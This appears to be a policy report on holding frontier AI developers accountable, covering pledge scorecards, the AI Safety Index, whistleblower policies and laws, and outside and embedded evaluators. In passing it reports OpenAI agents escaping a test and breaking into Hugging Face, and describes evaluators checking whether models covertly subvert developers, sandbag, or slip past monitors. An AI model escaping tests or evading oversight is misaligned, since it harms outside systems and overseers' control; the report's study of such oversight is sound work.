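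Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. This pledge commits them to restricting access to employees who need it, storing the weights securely and running a programme to detect insider threats. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies that scored zero but which gets 100% in the detailed scores. The average is 16.7% with Palantir at zero and 22.9% with it at 100%. At least ten of the 16 companies had published no adequate evidence of doing any of the three things.

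Some of those zeros matter less than others, because several signatories barely develop models of their own. Companies also have good reason to keep the details of how they protect their weights secret. But for each of the three measures, at least one company got the point, so a company can confirm that it has, for example, an insider-threat programme without explaining how to evade it.

Wang and colleagues recommend that pledges be more precise, suit each company's business, and require the company to report publicly on what it did. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but note that listing actions doesn't prove they were sufficient.

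A good score also doesn't guarantee what a company will do next. Google got six of the seven points for public reporting, based on evidence from the end of 2024. Three months later, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance (including whistleblowing policies) and information sharing. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, outside tests of the models and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise.

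| Company | Overall grade | Score | Winter 2025 grade | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | D- | F |
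| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | D- | F |

Companies received their lowest grades for existential safety, which concerns whether a company has a credible plan to control AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the three leading companies, which scored above the rest mainly because of their technical research and support for outside researchers.

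Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, and the institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Its F for current harms partly reflects reports that people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors. The measure also changed a little between editions. The institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, a new reviewer joined the panel, and xAI did not answer the survey this time.

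Small differences in grade deserve little attention. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02. If four reviewers graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by 0.04 (1 ÷ 4 ÷ 6), enough for a C+. The reviewers could also weight the indicators within a domain as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed or which indicators determined a grade.

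The institute's campaigning affects the index directly in at least one place. One indicator for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could be open about its models and still reject that policy. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, too little to explain the large gaps between companies. The choice of reviewers probably matters more, since several are prominent critics of the industry and existential safety counts for a sixth of the score.

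Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, because the businesses that use them decide which safety controls to add. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as those about monitoring, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

### What the scores measure

Only four companies appear in both studies, and their order is nearly the same.

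| Company | White House pledges, evidence to December 2024 | AI Safety Index, evidence to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |

OpenAI beat Anthropic by one point out of 30 in the pledge study, and its lead depends on a pledge that has little to do with safety. OpenAI got two of the three points for helping to solve society's greatest challenges, and Anthropic got none. Without that pledge, Anthropic would lead 24 to 23.

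A company can get 80% in one study and a C+ in the other because the standards differ. Wang and colleagues gave the point for a vague pledge if the company had taken any constructive step that met a minimum standard. The index's reviewers judged whether a company's precautions were good enough for the danger, and mostly decided they weren't.

Outsiders' judgments of Meta depended heavily on the evidence they considered. Wang and colleagues gave it the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit helpful steps even if the company's other conduct contradicted them. A reviewer for the index, who could also consider court cases and news reports, called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a jury finding of $375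 million.

The index therefore comes closer to measuring conduct, but it still depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute can't verify their claims and assumes that official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade the security of model weights, because companies reveal so little about it. The three leading companies all got their best grade for information sharing. Leaving out that domain would lower their scores by only about 0.1 to 0.2 and wouldn't change their order, but other domains, such as safety frameworks, also reward published documents.

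This gives companies a reason to work on whatever outsiders can see. A developer with one engineer free for a month could have that person draft a missing policy, which would probably raise its grade, or find and fix holes in its test environment, which might never affect any score. OpenAI ranked first in the index for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and used outside testers. That same month, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of its tests and broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers could not have known about the warnings inside OpenAI, and none of their indicators covered the security of the tests themselves.

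Scorecards can still improve conduct if companies care about their grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, though his role gives him an interest in believing this. Honest answers can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how the timing of its outside tests related to internal deployment, and it admitted that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use by its own staff. The institute criticised this and told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment earlier. Companies that had revealed nothing about their timing got no such criticism. Evaluators could remove part of the advantage of not answering by grading an unanswered question at least as harshly as a bad answer.

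## How staff raise concerns and what protects them

Employees can see things that the AI Safety Index's reviewers could not. An engineer may know that the testers examined an old version of the model, or that someone left a bad result out of the system card. The published documents would not show either problem, so many broken commitments become public only if an employee speaks up.

### A reporting channel, step by step

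OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is 13 pages long and took effect in January. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. Suppose an OpenAI engineer believes the company is about to release a model without a test that its Preparedness Framework requires.

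The policy lets employees, interns and contractors report a concern if they reasonably believe something is wrong, and it protects them even if they turn out to be mistaken.

The engineer then has to classify the report. OpenAI counts an intentional breach of a safety policy as "misconduct", but it lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" separately, under "AI safety concerns". It handles the two kinds of report very differently, and the engineer may not know whether somebody skipped the test on purpose.

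OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, the legal or personnel department, the Compliance team or an anonymous "Integrity Line". OpenAI prefers that staff first raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion at work, but they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. They may also go straight to a regulator without telling the company.

OpenAI's Integrity Line lets Compliance ask an anonymous reporter questions, and OpenAI says it can't see data that would identify the person. But the content of a report can still reveal who wrote it. If only four people knew about a missing test, for example, the company could narrow the source to those four.

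When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a rule. When someone raises a safety concern, Compliance and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, but the policy states that this is not a formal investigation. If the chief executive knew that a test was missing and chose to launch anyway, Compliance could close the report without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its own framework.

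The policy says a person who reports misconduct should get an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30. AIWI welcomed these deadlines, but they apply only to misconduct reports. Someone who raises a safety concern anonymously is promised only a message when the review is over.

OpenAI forbids retaliation and may dismiss a manager who retaliates. After some investigations, including those into harassment, it may check in 30 to 45 days later with the person who raised the concern. That is too soon to catch retaliation that comes as a poor annual review or a missed promotion.

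AIWI warns that such policies don't usually create rights an employee can enforce in court. It also cites research showing that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure alone can't show that, because if 95 of every 100 whistleblowers go to their employer first, they will make up most of the retaliation cases even if internal reporting is safer.

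### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, an indefinite promise not to criticise the company. People who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. According to the San Francisco Public Press, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders later told a US Senate hearing that signatories also couldn't reveal that the agreement existed.

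Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Vox exposed the terms on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained the clawback powers. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and it released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

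OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but this is a weak defence because the threat alone could silence people. OpenAI had opened its Integrity Line in April 2024, so for a time it invited employees to speak up while its exit agreements penalised them for speaking after they left.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and pointed to its hotline and safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A month later, whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff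 for raising concerns with federal regulators. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that the agreements also allegedly made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards.

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy that October. It said in its survey answers for the July 2026 index that it now uses non-disparagement clauses only where both sides have agreed to them. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict what people tell the public, but not what they tell the company or a regulator.

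### What the main developers have published

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using public documents and survey answers.

| Company | What the public can read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Its full policy | 5.4 |
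| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | A short statement that staff have protections | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics | 0.5 |
| Mistral | A statement that it has a policy | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | Nothing found | 0.0 |

The order of the top three means little. Google DeepMind's score rests largely on survey answers about a policy that outsiders can't read, and this year the company replied only that nothing had changed. The institute gave OpenAI no points for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it. It also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which AIWI could not find in the policy. Correcting both would not change OpenAI's score.

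OpenAI also claimed broader protection in one survey answer than its policy describes. Asked whether it protects staff who go to outsiders such as regulators or accredited journalists when internal channels fail, it chose "Full". But its note on that answer mentions only government agencies, and its policy lists media leaks as misconduct. Only the policy's appendix for the European Union describes any protection for going public. OpenAI also left former employees off the list of people it protects from retaliation, which is strange given the events of 2024.

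Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic told the institute its whistleblowing policy was not public. Anthropic has since published a policy, but AIWI points out that it covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework. Separate internal policies cover other misconduct. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is sensible because an employee who is unsure may not want to begin by accusing a colleague.

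Meta is writing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. Staff will be able to report anonymously, but every report will go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee with a complaint about the Chief AI Officer would therefore have good reason to take it elsewhere.

The institute's main criticism of Meta is that the company undermines a reasonable written policy by suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook. After she wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*, Meta argued that she had broken the agreement, which she signed when she left. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The memoir is not a report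 about AI safety, so the case doesn't show how Meta would treat one. But an AI researcher at Meta who has signed a similar agreement will probably give more weight to the risk of such a penalty than to the code of conduct.

No company earned any points for measuring whether its channel works, for example by tracking how many reports it receives and how many people suffer retaliation for making them. The institute notes that Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen publish annual whistleblowing statistics, so frontier developers could do the same.

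### What California's SB 53 protects

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some AI staff regardless of company policy. The law, as published by FindLaw, forbids frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger, or making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate.

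Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. AIWI found in January that OpenAI's policy did not include the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors, though the company may provide them in practice.

The most useful protection may be the rule on proof. An employee who sues after being fired has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have fired the employee anyway. Without such a rule, these disputes are very hard to settle. In January 2026 OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. The company says it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections.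 She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and SB 53 might not have helped her, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover that kind of harm.

That definition is narrow. The danger must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, raises the concern that staff will keep quiet because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk reaches the threshold. An OpenAI employee alarmed by the agents' behaviour in June 2026, before they broke into Hugging Face, would probably have struggled to show a risk of that size.

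Earlier drafts of the bill would have protected contractors, board members and all employees. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this to employees in safety roles, the San Francisco Public Press reported. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the narrowing was meant "to address opposition concerns". Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall the reasons for the late changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying that very broad protection would let more people misuse it and expose trade secrets.

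SB 53 leaves out contractors, which is a serious gap because developers often hire them to attack models to find weaknesses. But the law does protect people who report a danger before it causes harm, contrary to what the newspaper says. It also preserves an older California law that lets any employee report a suspected violation, and it expands what counts as a violation. LawAI points out that any employee can now tell the authorities that a large developer has broken its own safety framework or made a materially misleading statement about it. An engineer who knows about a skipped test is therefore better off reporting a breach of the framework than trying to predict a catastrophe.

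The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is very little for a business with revenue above $500 million, so a lawsuit by the employee is the greater deterrent. LawAI expects employees who sue to be entitled to damages, but the law is unclear enough about remedies to cause further litigation, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised data each year on reports from covered employees, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. This data should give the first evidence of whether anyone uses the law.

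### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, relies on the state's existing whistleblower law, which in some ways is stronger than California's.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees; for dangers that break no law, only those in safety roles | Employees and contractors | Also job applicants, suppliers, shareholders and people who help the reporter |
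| Dangers that break no law | Only catastrophic ones | Any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Mostly not, since the rules concern breaches of EU law |
| Going to the press | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | In limited cases, such as imminent danger to the public |

A contractor in New York who finds that a chatbot could seriously injure one person may have a claim, but the same contractor in California probably would not. The EU protects the most people, under a 2019 directive that has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. However, someone worried about a lawful product may be better protected in New York.

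The United States has no equivalent federal law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would cover employees and contractors nationwide. Congress had not passed it by January 2026, when AIWI, which Koch also leads, reviewed the position. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging lawmakers to expand the existing proposals. A bipartisan draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) could reduce protection if its final wording overrode SB 53 without replacing that law's provisions on staff. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI in September but had no quick route to passing a law.

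### When a company dissolves a safety team

Staff may also show their disagreement by leaving, and a company may break up their team. OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

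OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. This can help because safety researchers who sit with the people building a model may spot problems earlier. An outsider judging that explanation would need to know whether the researchers kept working on the same problems, with the same resources and at least as much influence. OpenAI made no comparable public promise of computing power to whoever took over the work, so its clearest commitment ended with the team.

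The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team matters less. OpenAI set up the team of six or seven people in September 2024 to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded it. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation, moved the members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". The team didn't test models or approve launches, so its closure is weak evidence that OpenAI's models became less safe.

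### Resignations and open letters in 2026

That same week, two researchers publicly left frontier developers. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He didn't describe a particular broken commitment. Anthropic noted that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of all its safeguards. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and argued in The New York Times that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit what users confide in the chatbot. OpenAI says advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

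Later that month, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse, as Anthropic had, to let the Pentagon use their AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and in March its head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned because she thought the company had rushed it. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out both uses.

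A resignation is good evidence that one person no longer wanted to stay, but weaker evidence of a problem at the company, because even a contented workforce loses people. If a developer has 300 safety staff and 10% leave in an ordinary year, that is 30 departures, or more than one every two weeks. Journalists could find a worrying pattern in those departures at any time. Safety staff leaving at twice the rate of other researchers would be stronger evidence, but companies don't publish those figures.

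What a departing employee says matters more than how many people leave. Hitzig objected to a publicly visible product decision, so readers could judge the argument. Sharma's letter gives them much less to check. A vague letter may still reflect a real problem, since a confidentiality agreement may prevent the writer from giving details. An open letter from current staff has the advantage that its signatories can still see, from inside, what their employer does next.

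A lack of resignations doesn't show that staff are satisfied. They may have shares they can't yet sell, or believe they can do more good by staying. When the people most willing to object leave, the company may have fewer internal disputes, and an outsider could easily mistake that for an improvement.

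## How outside evaluators check a developer

An outside evaluator, unlike an employee, can report a problem without risking a bad performance review or the loss of unvested shares. But the developer usually decides how much the evaluator can see. What the public learns depends on that access and on what the evaluator set out to check.

### Testing, auditing and judging the rules

Evaluators do three jobs that are easy to confuse. They test models, audit whether a company followed its own rules, and judge whether those rules are good enough.

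| Job | Access it needs | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The version due for release, with and without its safeguards, and the model's written reasoning | The evaluator didn't find the danger in the time available |
| Auditing compliance | Test logs, approvals, exceptions, internal messages and the staff involved | The company did what it had promised |
| Judging the rules | The safety framework, the reasoning behind its thresholds, and data on what the models can do | Following the rules would probably keep the risk acceptable |

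The invented company described earlier needed its filter to stop 99% of would-be weapon makers to keep the risk within its own tolerance. Suppose its framework requires only 95%. A tester confirms that the filter stops 96%, and an auditor confirms that staff ran the required test on the right version before launch. The company passes both checks, but the expected harm is four times what it said it would tolerate. Only an evaluator who judged whether the 95% requirement was strict enough would catch the problem.

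Developers have used outside testers for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave several organisations early versions of GPT-5, some with fewer safeguards. Some testers could also read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

Testers often depend on the company for evidence as well as access. When METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it had 10 business days with the model but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

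Outsiders can review a developer's methods when the experiments are too expensive to repeat. In 2025 OpenAI studied how dangerous its publicly downloadable gpt-oss models might become if a malicious user retrained them. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about that study. OpenAI reported adopting nine, and METR believes OpenAI at least partly addressed the six most urgent.

A reviewer can also accept a company's conclusion while rejecting its argument. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests.

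Audits of whether companies follow their own frameworks are less developed. Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that such outside assessments remain limited. Stelling and colleagues showed that it is possible to judge the rules from public documents, but they could not compare a company's thresholds with unpublished evidence about its models.

Testing a finished model also comes too late for dangers that arise earlier in development, as the Hugging Face incident did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore calls for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, which Apollo itself wants to do.

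METR had already begun to look at companies as a whole. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is launching something. Each participant approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

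### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer and has some access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies bring in embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. On 12 September, Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors. It wanted them to examine whether the evidence in a safety case holds up and whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That would combine testing with a compliance audit. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

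OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a later assessment of the monitors is preliminarily agreed |
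| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers; some findings public |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to an audit of a safety case. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI promises records that include behaviour its monitors flagged. To check the claim about internal use, Apollo would also need records of unflagged activity, because the most worrying attempts would be those the monitors missed.

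OpenAI restricts whom Apollo, an outside evaluator, can talk to. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to tell Apollo about a skipped test therefore can't do so confidentially, and would be better off going to a regulator.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can publicly report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

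According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can't publish results about such models. The public will therefore see results only for released models, although an unreleased one did most of the damage in July. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release.

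Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the same committee, or directly to the committee. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Its rules for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually means waiting periods before someone moves between an evaluator and the company it evaluates.

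### A promise of employee-like access

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety program falls far short of what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots".

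OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

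The critics are right that the programme falls short of what Altman pledged in September. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The absence of standards is a good reason to start cautiously, but Altman could have said in September that OpenAI would start with a limited pilot. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which it plausibly does, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. He also welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to choose four credible partners.

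Narrow access matters less for some questions than for others. METR doesn't need to read Slack to search a training run for misbehaviour. But an evaluator who can only request named records has to know what to ask for, so METR would need something like Slack to discover that staff in one team knew about a problem their leaders had never heard of, as happened with the agents' message board in May.

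On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive result would be a poor outcome, but much better than a reassuring report that hid the limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

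### What METR found at Anthropic

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants legislation to require them. METR had been working inside the company since 12 August, a month before the September promises, to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

The terms of METR's review of Anthropic resembled OpenAI's in some ways. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on the work. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal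 systems or unreleased models.

METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement, from a combined index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

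The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. One explanation is that the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

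METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check that evidence themselves. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, because rivals would want evidence about what makes AI research faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

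METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it told the public. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That number matters because doubled progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

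METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording wasn't false, since it matched the company's central estimate, but someone reading only the public version could not have known how close the company thought it was to the threshold.

The published findings were also specific enough for others to use. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project and had not seen the unredacted report, compared them with the text of Anthropic's policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it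 had done so. Keeping its earlier answer would have been awkward for Anthropic, though the timing doesn't prove that METR's work changed that answer.

### Money, access and careers

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset that developer. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. An assessor might still soften a report in the hope of another contract. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR avoids this by refusing payment for risk assessments, though it accepts access and free use of models. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either. But evaluators that refuse payment must find money elsewhere, which limits how many people they can send.

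Unpaid evaluators still need the developer to invite them back. OpenAI chose its four assessors, and it decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access. If two evaluators are equally competent but one publishes harsher reports, a developer could invite back only the milder one, without ever interfering with a report. Transluce has promised to publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined. That would expose some of this pressure, but it would not reveal whether OpenAI had quietly chosen not to renew an agreement.

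Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contracting for OpenAI. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps debug a training run isn't well placed to certify it.

Developers' control over what assessors publish has loosened since 2025. OpenAI's sample contract terms from that year required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing, and made the terms of the agreement confidential. The 2026 assessors can describe their terms and say whether redactions affected their conclusions.

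If an evaluator finds a serious fault on 1 March and must give the developer 60 days to fix it before publishing the finding, a model launched on 15 March will be on sale for over six weeks before the public hears about the fault. A waiting period makes sense for a weakness that criminals could exploit, but it makes much less sense for a finding that the company skipped a test, because publishing that helps no attacker.

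People also move between AI developers and the organisations that study them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should verify developers' claims, records in its author notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another works at Transluce, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. This does not show that the report is biased, and banning such moves would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it. Cooling-off periods reduce that incentive if they are long enough.

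### The comparison with financial auditing

Gallagher points to financial auditing as a better arrangement. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. A separate firm checks whether a company's accounts follow those rules. But an AI developer writes its own safety framework, so even a fully independent auditor would check the company against standards the company chose.

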